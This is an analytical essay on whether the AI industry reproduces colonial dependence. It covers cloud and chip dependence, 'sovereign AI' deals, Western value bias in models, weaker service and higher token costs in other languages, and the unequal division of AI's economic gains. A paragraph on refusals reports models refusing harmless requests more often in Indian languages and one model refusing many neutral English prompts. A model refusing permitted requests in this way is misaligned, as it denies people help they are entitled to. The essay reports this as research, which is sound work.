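Foreign companies supply 80 to 90 per cent of Africa's cloud services, according to figures from a discussion with the South African scholar Geci Karuri-Sebina, reported in *The illusion of African AI sovereignty* (Moloto, 2026). Europe is in much the same position, and some of the states trying to reduce their dependence are former colonial powers. Synergy Research Group, a market research company, estimated in 2025 that European providers had only about 15 per cent of their own cloud market.

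The European Union has proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act with four levels of sovereignty, which require more European ownership and local storage for more sensitive work. Huynh calls these levels "a price list", because the EU accepts higher costs and weaker technology for some tasks and leaves the rest to American companies. The French model developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, mostly from ASML, but it is building data centres with Nvidia and still depends on American chips. Its German counterpart, Aleph Alpha, agreed to a takeover by Cohere, a Canadian company.

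Britain chose to rely on an American partner for part of its plans, and OpenAI then decided on its own to shelve its Stargate UK data centre project. Britain and France are therefore dependent in Dos Santos's sense, since decisions abroad condition what they can build, and the pattern of control no longer matches that of the old empires. Their dependence is less dangerous than Nigeria's because they can afford better protection against such decisions.

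### Sovereignty for sale

American companies now sell AI systems to countries worried about this dependence. Stanford HAI's brief puts Nvidia's revenue from "sovereign AI" at roughly $30 billion, or 14 per cent of its total. It also counts 25 countries with Nvidia-backed "AI factories", which are complete data centres often run by the national telephone company. By June 2026, OpenAI had 18 partnerships under its OpenAI for Countries programme. The company offers models adapted to local languages, sometimes running on local machines, but customers can't inspect or retrain them. Iceland offered Icelandic-language data in exchange for access.

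Stanford HAI's researchers point out that leaving these suppliers is expensive. A country that moved from Nvidia to a rival would have to rewrite much of its software, and the strongest rivals are also American. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, thereby acknowledging that they might receive one. Buyers do benefit, since their records stay in the country and some local developers get their first access to advanced chips. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all given money to Stanford HAI, and one of the four researchers advises Google. The brief criticizes all four companies, but they benefit from its advice to accept some dependence on American suppliers.

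### The comparison with oil

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* compares these sales with the way American and British companies ran the Middle East's oil industry. Aramco, then American-owned, hired historians and political scientists and described its business as a partnership that was modernising Saudi Arabia. Nvidia uses similar language about AI. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company confined disputes to complicated royalty formulas, so officials argued over percentages while the company kept control of the oil. Likewise, a government that negotiates over where its data is stored may never ask who can change the model.

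The comparison with oil works best for skills. Oil companies trained local people to operate particular machines but kept most engineering and research elsewhere, so producing countries still needed foreign experts after nationalising the industry. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 developers in India. Its NeMo software for building models is open-source, but using it in production requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per chip per year. Over four years, this adds at least $18,000 to the cost of a $30,000 chip. The paper suggests measuring how much of people's training would be useful with another company's products, much as Aramco, now Saudi-owned, scores its suppliers on local training and research.

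The comparison with oil works badly for ownership, as the paper partly concedes. Oil companies extracted a resource the host country already had, while AI companies bring their product with them. Saudi Arabia could buy out Aramco's American owners in the 1970s and keep pumping, because the oil was in Saudi ground. If Kenya seized a foreign data centre, it would get chips that lose their value within a few years and no right to the next model. Oil exporters could also raise prices together because their customers had few substitutes, whereas an AI developer can do without the data of almost any single country.

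Open-weight models also differ from oil in that a country can download one once and copy it for every ministry and university, paying almost nothing beyond the cost of computing. A government that wants to follow the oil producers' example would therefore gain little by seizing data centres. It would do better to train engineers who can run and modify any company's model, and to keep copies of the best open models while developers still release them.

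## Languages and values built into foreign models

An engineer who modifies a downloaded foreign model still starts from what its developer put into it. Critics who call models foreign in this sense make three separate claims: that models answer as Westerners would, that they serve speakers of other languages worse, and that they change what people write or think. The first two problems can occur separately. A model could produce flawless Yoruba but still give advice that reflects Californian values, or it could reflect its users' values but cost them five times as much per sentence.

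### How values get into a model

Suppose a woman in Lagos asks a chatbot whether to take a job abroad when her parents expect her, as the eldest child, to stay. The reply depends on the model's training text, which is largely English and often comes from places where adults are expected to make such decisions themselves. It also depends on which replies human raters preferred. The raters may live in Nairobi, but they follow the company's instructions. Some developers also use written principles in training, as Anthropic does for Claude with a document it calls a constitution. Finally, the reply depends on what the model assumes by default about a user who has said nothing about herself.

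The later stages of training may matter more than the training text, which critics tend to stress. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) cites David Rozado's finding that models were fairly neutral on political tests before fine-tuning and leaned left after it. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) argues the opposite about "national" models built on foreign ones, saying that fine-tuning changes their style, while their knowledge and cultural assumptions come from the base model. Câmara runs a company that develops a rival design. If Rozado is right, the Nigerian team behind N-ATLAS could change its model's advice more easily than Câmara suggests. Changing how the model splits up words would be harder, since that comes with the base model, and it affects the price of using the model.

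### Western answers

Researchers usually measure a model's values by giving it a survey written for people. Many plot the results on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which two political scientists designed to compare countries. The version AI researchers use is based on ten questions about happiness, trust, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, political priorities and the qualities children should learn.

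To draw the map, researchers put each country's average answers on a common scale. They then use principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the ten answers that best separates the countries, and a second sum that is uncorrelated with the first. These sums are the map's two coordinates, one running from "survival" to "self-expression" values and the other from "traditional" to "secular-rational" values. Accepting homosexuality, for instance, moves a respondent towards self-expression, and calling God very important moves them towards tradition. In 2024, Yan Tao and colleagues applied the same calculation to the answers of five OpenAI models, and all five landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

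People rarely ask a chatbot to fill in a survey, so Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, tested advice instead. The audit put ten personal dilemmas, including arranged marriage and the eldest child's job abroad, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for users from ten countries. Two other language models scored the 840 replies from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted the country's average answer to a related survey question, rescaled to the same range. On a woman's career after marriage, India's average is 2.08, so a reply that scored 3.9 was too individualist by:

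3.9 − 2.08 = 1.82

The average gap between the models' advice and the survey answers was +0.76, where a positive number means the advice was more individualist. The gap was +1.85 for Nigeria and +0.82 for India, but −0.43 for Japan. Gemini leaned toward individualism about half as far as Claude did. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the emphasis on personal autonomy in Claude's written principles helps explain its lean, but GPT-5.4, which doesn't use those principles, leaned about as far.

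Some of this pattern is arithmetic, because the audit's overall scores for the countries run from 1.94 for Nigeria to 4.07 for Japan. A model that gave everyone the same neutral advice, scoring 3, would look too individualist in Nigeria by 1.06 and too collectivist in Japan by 1.07. The Japanese result can therefore be explained without the audit's explanation that models have absorbed old stereotypes of Japan. The individualist lean is harder to explain this way, because Germany, which scores above 3, also had a positive gap (+0.68). But the audit used only one basic wording for each dilemma, and wording matters a great deal.

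Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave the ten map questions to twelve models from the United States, France, China and a Saudi-Chinese partnership. They used 30 versions of the instructions, in neutral, friendly and combative tones. Two models refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten, four of them Chinese, all landed in the self-expression half of the map under neutral instructions, but their positions within that half were erratic. Changing the tone alone moved the French model Mistral-7B by 2.4 map units, about as far apart as some countries are on the map. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same family, were three units apart.

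To judge when an answer says anything about a particular model, Nguyen and Ahmad calculate a ratio for each model and question:

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) ÷ σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation, a measure of spread. The first is the spread when the same prompt is repeated, the second is the spread across different wordings, and the third is the spread between the average answers of different models. Suppose that a model's rating of abortion on a ten-point scale varies by 0.6 between repeats and by 0.8 between wordings, while the models' averages vary by 1.1:

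(0.6 + 0.8) ÷ 1.1 ≈ 1.27

The ratio is above 1, so the noise is larger than the differences being measured. This happened in 49 of 117 valid pairs of model and question, or 42 per cent. The formula is deliberately strict. If the two kinds of noise are independent, the usual way to combine them is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 1.0 here and a ratio of 0.91.

A high ratio is compatible with a shared Western lean, because the "signal" is only the difference between models. If every model gave exactly Swedish answers, that difference would be zero and the ratio would be enormous, even though all the models leaned the same way. Nguyen and Ahmad have shown that ten answers are too few to call one model more Danish than another. Their finding doesn't undermine the claim of a shared lean, at least in English, the only language they used.

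Chinese models can misrepresent Chinese people's values, which complicates the colonial critique. Czolgowski and Iyasele asked three models to rate the importance of God as 63 kinds of people from China, Slovakia and the United States would. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, fitted Chinese respondents worst. Those respondents gave an average rating of 2.8 out of 10, but the model mostly answered 7 or 8 for them. This is one question and a very small model, but it suggests that a country switching from American to Chinese suppliers should not expect its chatbots to express Chinese values.

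### Worse service in other languages

The evidence that models perform worse in some languages is less disputed, though the size of the gap depends heavily on the model. *HealMed* (2026), a medical test, has 1,000 questions in each of nine languages, and two bilingual medical experts checked every translation. On the multiple-choice and logic questions, five closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were on average 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points less accurate in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in six well-resourced languages, such as English and Chinese. For Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model, the gap was 26.8 points. No open-weight model got more than 60 per cent right in the three less-resourced languages, while the closed models got 79 to 84 per cent. Across all 14 models, accuracy was 15 points lower in Swahili than in English and 29 points lower in Zulu, but only 6 points lower in Thai.

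This complicates the advice to escape dependence by running an open model. A hospital in Durban that ran one would be safe from a foreign cut-off but might get much worse answers in Zulu. But the open models in the test date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

Many multilingual tests miss such problems because they consist of translated mathematics or quiz questions. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, found that models mostly reason through these questions in English. They had models translate English passages into other languages and back, then compared the two English versions. Leading open models scored above 88 out of 100 on widely used languages and below 50 on the least-resourced ones. A score under 80 means a person should check the text. Writing in a language seems to be harder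 for models than reading it. According to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), Gemini 2.0 sorted Swahili and Amharic texts by topic about as well as English ones, but models had much more trouble translating into African languages.

Speakers of many languages also pay more. Companies charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, and a model's tokenizer, the program that splits up text, keeps common English words whole while breaking rarer languages into fragments. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, counted the tokens needed for the same 2,009 sentences, with English as 1:

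| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Sarvam 105B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 1.47 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

They estimate that a customer-service bot on GPT-4o that costs $600 a month in English would cost about $3,000 in Odia. In Odia, it would cost about $54 on the Indian company Sarvam's model, partly because Sarvam's prices are far lower. The comparison doesn't account for the quality of the answers, but it does show that a national model can have benefits besides protection against a cut-off, since Sarvam had a reason to build a tokenizer for Odia.

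*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) found that African languages need a median of 1.88 times as many tokens as English on GPT-5's tokenizer, rising to 7.4 times for Amharic and 8.9 for Bambara in the N'Ko script. The extra tokens slow down replies and use up the model's limited working memory. The African median is close to the global one, which *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) puts between 1.69 and 2.15, depending on the tokenizer, based on 124 translations of the same news texts. French needs 31 to 58 per cent more tokens than English, and it needs more than Chinese does on six of seven tokenizers. The penalty therefore follows script and the amount of text online more closely than it follows colonial history. Most of these researchers work for companies with products to promote, but anyone can check their token counts.

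Refusals show no such consistent pattern across languages. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports that models refused under 3 per cent of harmless requests in English, but refused them more often in Indian languages in all 20 comparisons. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English, many of them mentioning Black people, and none in Swahili. On *HealMed*'s open medical questions, GPT-5.4 refused almost nothing in any language. Safety training done mainly in English apparently carries over unpredictably to other languages, which can mean that Swahili speakers get fewer refusals but are also less protected from harmful answers.

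### What happens to people's writing

Western answers and bad Zulu matter much less if users ignore them. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) is the best-known test of whether they do. In the study, 60 Indians and 58 Americans recruited online wrote three short pieces in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking their boss for leave. Thirty-six of the Indians and 29 of the Americans saw autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, and the rest wrote without them.

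The model always suggested pizza or sushi first when people wrote about food, and Christmas first when they wrote about festivals. No Indian participant writing without suggestions chose sushi as a favourite food, while three writing with them did. Christmas's share of the Indian participants' festival essays rose only slightly with suggestions, from 12.5 to 13.9 per cent, so most people ignored that suggestion.

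The changes in style were larger. The researchers converted each essay into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared Indian and American essays on the same topic. Average similarity rose from 0.48 without AI suggestions to 0.54 with them, an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.44, between the conventional thresholds for small and medium. To see which group's writing shifted more towards the other's, they compared writers using AI in one country with writers working without it in the other. Suggestions brought Indians closer to how Americans wrote without AI (d = 0.22) more than they brought Americans closer to how Indians did (d = 0.12). A simple classifier predicted each writer's country correctly 90.6 per cent of the time without AI and 83.5 per cent with it. On the leave emails, which mention no food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 83 to 60 per cent.

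Some of this convergence would happen whenever people write with the same model. Essays also became more alike within each country, and the Indians took more of their text from the model (53 per cent, against 42 for the Americans), so their writing would be expected to change more. Agarwal and colleagues reply that heavier reliance is itself a cultural difference, and that removing it from the analysis would hide the harm. That is reasonable if the question is what happens to Indian writing, but leaving it in makes the result weaker evidence that the model's Western content caused the change. The statistics are also weaker than they look, because the main similarity test treats 6,960 pairs of essays as independent, although they come from 118 people.

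Indians finished 35 per cent faster with the tool's suggestions and Americans 30 per cent faster, a difference that could be chance. The paper says that Americans gained more from the tool, but this was true only per accepted suggestion.

The experiment tested one model from 2024, only in English, in a single session, with Indians who work on an American-style crowdsourcing site. It measured writing, not belief. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues found in 2023 that people who wrote about social media with a model deliberately made to favour one opinion moved towards that opinion in a survey afterwards. Nobody has shown the same effect for the milder, unintended bias of an ordinary chatbot over months of use. Agarwal and colleagues call their result concrete evidence of AI colonialism. It is good evidence of a nudge that users could decline, though declining is harder in software that gives them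 no way to tell the model who they are.

### Whose values within a country

An obvious remedy is to make models answer as people in the user's country would. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to do this on four models, using 101 survey questions. Asking in the local language, without naming a country, moved three of the four models slightly further from local answers. Mentioning the user's country helped a little for every model except Qwen. Asking the model to predict how someone from that country would answer worked best for three models. For GPT-5.4, this reduced the average distance from national answers from 0.343 to 0.270, on a scale from 0 to 1. So a model can predict Egyptian opinion, for example, better than its default answers to Egyptians suggest, and developers could make more use of that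 ability.

Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether a developer should match a model's answers to a country's. If 62 per cent of a country's people choose one of two answers, a model that always gives that answer matches the country as well as any single answer can, but it contradicts the other 38 per cent every time. Training can make this worse. Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned a Polish model on the most common answers of the five groups it had represented worst, all American. Its fit to those groups improved by 17 per cent, but the groups it represented worst were now elderly Chinese people.

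Models differ most from local opinion on the topics where matching the majority view could do the most harm. In the ten-country audit, the largest gap (+1.85) was on women's careers after marriage. Closing it would mean advising an Indian wife more often to put her career second because other Indians think she should. Uganda passed a law in 2023 that allows the death penalty for some homosexual acts. If a gay Ugandan asked about himself, a model fully aligned with local opinion would give him the view of the majority that supports such laws. Governments can also dictate a model's values regardless of what users believe. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". Agarwal and colleagues warn that treating "India" as a single culture may add to the erasure they describe.

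The Western default is no more neutral, since an American company chose it for the woman in Lagos. Telling her to follow her heart may be bad advice if she would lose her family's support and has no welfare state to fall back on. But a model can take that into account without adopting her neighbours' judgment. It can describe the likely consequences for a woman in Lagos who leaves, and how people there disagree about leaving. Spelling, festivals and forms of address are easier to adapt to local custom, because users can ask for something else if, for example, a model suggests Diwali before Christmas to an Indian user who would prefer otherwise.

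Letting each user choose how a model responds would avoid imposing an average on everyone. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that writing tools could ask for a personal profile or samples of the user's own prose. But a woman in Lagos would then have to tell a foreign company about her religion, family and politics to get advice that suits her. An open-weight model running locally would keep those details private, but it may well give worse advice if she writes in Yoruba.

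## How the economic gains are divided between countries

A foreign model could give a woman in Lagos excellent advice in Yoruba while Nigeria fell further behind the countries that build such models. Dependency theorists expected trade in general to work this way, and economists have turned parts of their theory into testable claims.

### Raw materials against manufactured goods

The Prebisch–Singer hypothesis holds that raw materials lose value relative to manufactured goods over the long run, as Prebisch's British trade figures suggested. To explain this, Prebisch stressed the bargaining power of workers at the centre. Hans Singer, another United Nations economist, published the same idea in 1950 but put more weight on demand. A family whose income doubles may buy a second car, but it won't eat twice as much bread, and manufacturers find ways to use less metal or replace it with synthetic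 materials.

The evidence is mixed on the hypothesis that commodity prices fall over the long run relative to the prices of manufactured goods. *The Long-Run Behaviour of the Terms of Trade*, a United Nations University study, tested 24 commodity prices from 1900 to 2010 and found that only some supported the hypothesis. Every series contained an abrupt break, so a single trend line through the whole period can mislead. In 2010 David Harvey and colleagues used records going back as far as 1650 and found a long-run decline for 11 of 25 commodities and a long-run rise for none. Farm products generally fit the hypothesis better than metals do, so the hypothesis is a better guide for a coffee exporter than for a country that sells copper to AI companies.

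Applied to AI itself, the hypothesis has so far got the direction wrong. GPT-4 cost $30 per million tokens of input when OpenAI launched it in March 2023. In July 2024 the company began selling GPT-4o mini, a model of roughly similar ability, for $0.15. At the average copper price in each year, a tonne of copper would have bought:

2023: $8,480 ÷ $30 ≈ 283 million tokens

2024: $9,150 ÷ $0.15 = 61,000 million tokens

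On an index like Prebisch's, with 2023 set at 100, the figure for 2024 is above 21,000. But that figure compares only two models, and few businesses were satisfied for long with what a 2023 model could do. A company whose competitors use the newest model has to pay the price of that model too.

### Thirlwall's rule

A country can also fall behind when prices are stable. In 1979 the British economist Anthony Thirlwall asked how fast a country can grow before it runs short of foreign currency. His answer depends on the income elasticity of demand, the percentage by which demand for something rises when the buyers' income rises by 1 per cent.

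Call the elasticity for a country's exports ε and the one for its imports π. If world income grows at a rate z, exports grow at ε × z. If the country's own income grows at a rate y, its imports grow at π × y. Imports can't outrun exports for decades, because foreign lenders eventually stop covering the difference. Setting the two growth rates equal gives:

y = (ε × z) ÷ π

Suppose that world income grows by 3 per cent a year and that the elasticities are 0.8 for exports and 1.6 for imports:

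(0.8 × 3%) ÷ 1.6 = 1.5%

The country's exports grow by 2.4 per cent a year, and its imports grow that fast when national income grows by only 1.5 per cent. The country therefore grows half as fast as the world economy.

Thirlwall found that the rule matched the growth of rich countries after the Second World War fairly well, and later studies found the same for many other countries. Critics reply that the match is nearly automatic. If a country's exports and imports both grew by 2.4 per cent and its income by 1.5 per cent, an economist who estimates the elasticities from those figures will get 0.8 and 1.6, and the rule will give 1.5 per cent whatever caused the growth. Paul Krugman argued in 1989 that the causation runs the other way, because fast-growing countries develop new products and so export more. The rule is safer for thinking about what would raise or lower the limit on growth than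 for forecasting.

AI could change both elasticities. Spending on foreign models that rises faster than income raises π, though the sums are small so far. If a million Kenyans paid $20 a month for a chatbot, they would spend $240 million a year, about 1 per cent of what Kenya spends on imports.

Lost exports could matter much more. Call centres and other outsourced office work earned the Philippines about $38 billion in 2024, roughly a third of its export income. If foreign clients use AI for that work instead, ε falls. If ε fell from 0.8 to 0.6, the country in the example could grow by only 1.1 per cent a year. A software company in Lagos that uses AI to win foreign customers would raise ε.

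### Where the money goes

Nobody can say exactly how much poorer countries pay for foreign AI, because trade statistics combine it with other computer services. Investment figures are clearer. Yadav (2026), in *Global AI*, reports that companies invested $581.7 billion in AI in 2025, more than double the year before, and that most of it went to countries that already lead in research and hardware. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026) finds that about three-quarters of the data centre capacity under construction in September 2025 was in the United States.

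Chip companies have made much larger profits than model developers. Nvidia made a net profit of $31.9 billion on sales of $57 billion in the three months to October 2025, while Anthropic was still making an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. A country can get a share of such profits by owning stock, as Norway does through its oil fund, but most poor countries have no comparable savings to invest.

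### Who uses AI

AI use is spread more widely across countries than AI investment. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in each period. The table combines the 2025 figures cited by Brookings, first-quarter 2026 figures from Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), and second-quarter figures from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

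| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap as widening, which is true in percentage points. The ratio has hardly moved, and between the last two periods use grew slightly faster in the South. The worldwide rate was 18.8 per cent, which implies that about 79 per cent of working-age people live in what Microsoft counts as the South (a group that must include China for the figures to add up). Then the South's share of all AI users is:

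0.79 × 16.2 ÷ 18.8 ≈ 68 per cent

About two-thirds of the people who use AI live in the Global South. Microsoft bases its figures on data from its own products and adjusts for other devices, so the figures are least certain where most people go online by phone.

The value of that use is divided far more unequally. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, estimates this value from samples of a million conversations with Claude. It multiplies the hours that AI saves on each task by local wages, then scales the result up to all AI services. The time saved is worth 4.2 per cent of GDP in high-income countries, about 0.6 per cent in middle-income countries and 0.1 per cent in low-income countries. High-income countries get 96 per cent of the total value.

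Some of that concentration comes from how the paper measures gains. It values an hour saved in Kampala at less because Ugandan wages are lower, and its data leave out China, where Anthropic doesn't operate. It also assumes that users of other chatbots live in the same places as Claude's users, who may be richer than most. Even so, a gap of 40 to 1 relative to GDP is too large for the method alone to explain.

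Forecasts also show richer countries gaining more, though by a smaller margin. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual et al., 2025), another IMF paper, estimates that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal et al., 2026) projects that AI will add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to income growth in OECD countries over the next decade. After ten years at those rates, AI would have raised income by about 9 percentage points more in the country that gained most than in the one that gained least.

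Poorer countries gain less mainly because they use AI less and have fewer jobs in finance, software and similar services, where it helps most. India is an exception. Under an optimistic assumption about adoption, Filippucci and colleagues estimate its gain at 0.4 to 1 point, about as high as the United States' gain.

### The case for optimism

A wider gap is compatible with everyone becoming better off, and there are good reasons to expect that. Users of a new technology usually gain far more than its inventors earn. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations since 1948. AI looks similar so far. Fan and Nguyen value the time saved at $2.7 trillion a year, about 23 times the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at late-2026 rates. Their lowest estimate, $1.6 trillion, is still about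 14 times that revenue. (Claude itself estimated how long each task takes with and without AI, so both figures may be too generous.)

Latecomers also avoid most of the development costs. Kenya adopted mobile phones without first building landlines to every village, and Nigeria built its N-ATLAS model on one that Meta had paid to train. Countries can also use frontier AI without building it. In the first quarter of 2026, the United Arab Emirates led Microsoft's ranking of AI use with a rate of 70.1 per cent, while the United States came 21st.

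People with the least access to experts may gain the most from each use, since a chatbot's medical advice helps someone more if they live a day's journey from a doctor. Countries can also benefit from AI they don't use. Filippucci and colleagues find that cheaper imports from countries that adopt AI could provide up to half of the gains from AI in some Latin American economies.

In the same model, a country that relied only on cheaper imports would lose export sales to competitors that had adopted AI, so its income would barely rise. If every country adopted AI as fast as the United States, even the countries that gained least would see annual productivity growth rise by 0.7 percentage points instead of 0.1. The model leaves out AI companies' profits and the possibility that clients bring outsourced work home, so it is of little use for assessing the Philippines' problem.

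Some popular forecasts are much less reliable. Brookings repeats a claim that AI could add $1.2 trillion to Africa's economy by 2030, or about 6 per cent of GDP. Those figures imply an economy of $20 trillion, but Africa's is about $3 trillion.

### What field experiments found

Experiments can show whether individual users in poorer countries benefit from AI. In one of the most encouraging, in 2024, Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank offered secondary pupils in Benin City, Nigeria, six weeks of after-school English lessons with Microsoft's Copilot and a teacher. Pupils offered the lessons scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than those who weren't, a large effect for such a short programme. But the comparison group got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may come from the additional teaching.

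Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that the design of AI software greatly affected how well pupils did in mathematics. Nearly a thousand pupils in Turkey, a middle-income country, practised with one of two versions of GPT-4 or without AI. Compared with pupils who had no AI, those with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems but did 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127 per cent, and its users did about as well in the exam as pupils who had practised without AI.

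In Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small business owners access to an adviser built on GPT-4 through WhatsApp. It had no clear effect on average business performance. Performance improved by about 15 per cent for owners who had been doing well before the study and fell by about 8 per cent for those who had been doing badly.

This contradicts a common finding from richer countries. Imas notes in *Who Uses AI (and How)?* that controlled studies tend to find the biggest gains among the least experienced workers. Those workers usually do a set task, such as answering a customer, while a shop owner has to judge which advice suits the shop.

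Penda Health, a Nairobi clinic chain, worked with OpenAI to test software that checks clinicians' decisions as they write their notes. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, according to doctors who reviewed a sample. Slightly fewer of their patients said they felt no better afterwards (3.8 per cent, against 4.3), but the difference could be due to chance.

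All four projects provided the software and the staff to support it. Kapur and Rosenberg of New America argue in *Closing the Adoption Gap* that the harder problem is getting AI to work where money is short and the state has limited capacity, a problem that a trial with its own staff largely avoids.

### Exclusion instead of exploitation

The most pessimistic forecast is that rich countries will stop needing poor ones. Lechuga López and Lara (2026) observe in *The Invisibility Hypothesis* that colonialism, "despite all its brutality, depended on people", while advanced AI might not. In their worst case, AI does the work and the world economy no longer needs the labour or markets of much of the Global South, only its land and minerals.

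They think a slower kind of exclusion is more likely. As AI systems take over decisions about loans, insurance and contracts, they will favour people whose identity and income they can verify. A market trader in Kampala with no written accounts can't get a loan, so she builds up no credit record and the next system rejects her too. She loses access even though no machine has replaced her. Richer people in the same city keep their access, so the exclusion creates inequality within countries as well as between them.

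Fan and Nguyen's data fit that last point. In Tanzania, nearly all the measured time savings come from professional occupations, which account for fewer than 5 per cent of workers. But not using a chatbot is different from being refused a loan, and *The Invisibility Hypothesis* contains no measurements of its own.

Kenya's experience with digital credit is mixed. Phone-based lenders used call and payment records to lend to millions of people whom banks had ignored, which made informal workers more visible to lenders. But by 2019 these lenders had also put more than two million Kenyans on credit blacklists, many of them over tiny debts. These people lost access to credit because lenders had records on them, which is nearly the opposite of the hypothesis.

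The worst case also depends on how much leverage poor countries would keep. Their workers are already losing bargaining power, as the decline of routine data work shows, but their consumers still give them some leverage. Yadav places the largest and fastest-growing groups of users in India, Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and neighbouring markets, and in November 2025 OpenAI began offering Indians a free year of a paid ChatGPT plan. Poor countries would lose this leverage in the scenario that Lechuga López and Lara fear, because people whose labour is no longer in demand would have little money to spend.

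Minerals would keep their value no matter how capable AI became, and Congo's cobalt quotas show that a government can use its minerals to bargain. But a government that depends on mining royalties has less reason to care whether its citizens can find work.

Even then, people left out of the AI economy would lose their export income, but they could still work, grow food and trade with one another, much as they do now. They would be in much greater danger if AI companies or their own governments wanted the land, water and electricity they depend on, because they would have little to offer in exchange for keeping these resources.

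## Where the comparison with historical colonialism holds and fails

Some colonisers wanted land and had little use for its inhabitants, so Lechuga López and Lara are only partly right that colonialism depended on people. In the 1830s the United States drove 46,000 Native Americans from their homelands and opened 25 million acres to settlers, as Tuck and Yang recount in *Decolonization is not a metaphor* (2012). They call this settler colonialism, in which the colonisers come to stay, and distinguish it from external colonialism, in which colonisers carry off crops, metals or workers to enrich themselves at home. Their present-day examples of external colonialism include minerals for "high tech devices", so AI may resemble this kind of colonialism but not the settler kind.

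### Seven features of colonial rule

| Feature | Historical case | AI industry | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest and violence | The East India Company's army took Bengal in 1757 | Supplies armies and buys minerals from a war zone, but conquers nobody | Absent |
| Loss of self-government | Britain annexed New Zealand in 1840 | Governments keep their powers but have little say over chips and models | Partial |
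| Forced labour | Spain drafted Andean villagers to mine silver at Potosí | Hires data workers, who can quit at a cost | Absent in data work |
| Seizure of land | The United States removed Native Americans in the 1830s | Uses small sites, a few of them disputed | Mostly absent |
| Trade monopoly | The Dutch East India Company seized the nutmeg trade in 1621 | A few suppliers dominate, and American rules limit who can buy | Partial |
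| Racial hierarchy | France gave Algerian Muslims a separate penal code in 1881 | Has no formal ranking, but some old inequalities persist | Partial |
| Civilising mission | Virginia's charter of 1606 promised to spread Christianity | Promises that AI will help poor countries to advance | Close |

The East India Company, a London trading company, opened its first post in India in 1611. *From Bloody Hell to Landless Empire* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how the company won the Battle of Plassey in 1757, installed a puppet ruler in Bengal and had about 260,000 soldiers by 1800. Its response to the rebellion of 1857, and the famines that followed, killed roughly 800,000 people. No AI company has done anything comparable. Armies do use AI to choose targets, and M23 fighters have allegedly beaten miners to death at Rubaya, but neither is fighting to put an AI company in power.

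Colonisers also used treaties. In 1840 Māori leaders signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Britain. Ypi's *What's Wrong with Colonialism* compares its two versions. In the English text, the chiefs gave up "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty", while the Māori text promised them the "unqualified exercise of their chieftainship", which sounds very much like sovereignty.

Couldry and Mejias compare the long terms of service that people accept with one click to the Requerimiento, a declaration that Spanish conquerors read to indigenous Americans who could not understand it. It told them to accept Spanish rule or face dispossession and enslavement. But a person who refuses an app's terms loses access to the app, and a government that refuses a foreign company's terms still governs its country. Countries such as Brazil still have no say in American decisions about which chips they can buy.

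The likeness is weakest for labour and land. From the 1570s Spanish officials made Andean villages send roughly 13,000 men a year to Potosí, whereas no government sends people to label images in Nairobi. The 25 million acres that the United States took come to about 10.1 million hectares, and Google's site in Uruguay covers 30:

10,100,000 ÷ 30 ≈ 337,000

The removals of the 1830s therefore opened as much land as about 337,000 such data centres would occupy. The Anacé's complaint about TikTok's site in Brazil resembles colonial dispossession in form, since they say outsiders are using their land without consulting them, but the area involved is tiny by comparison.

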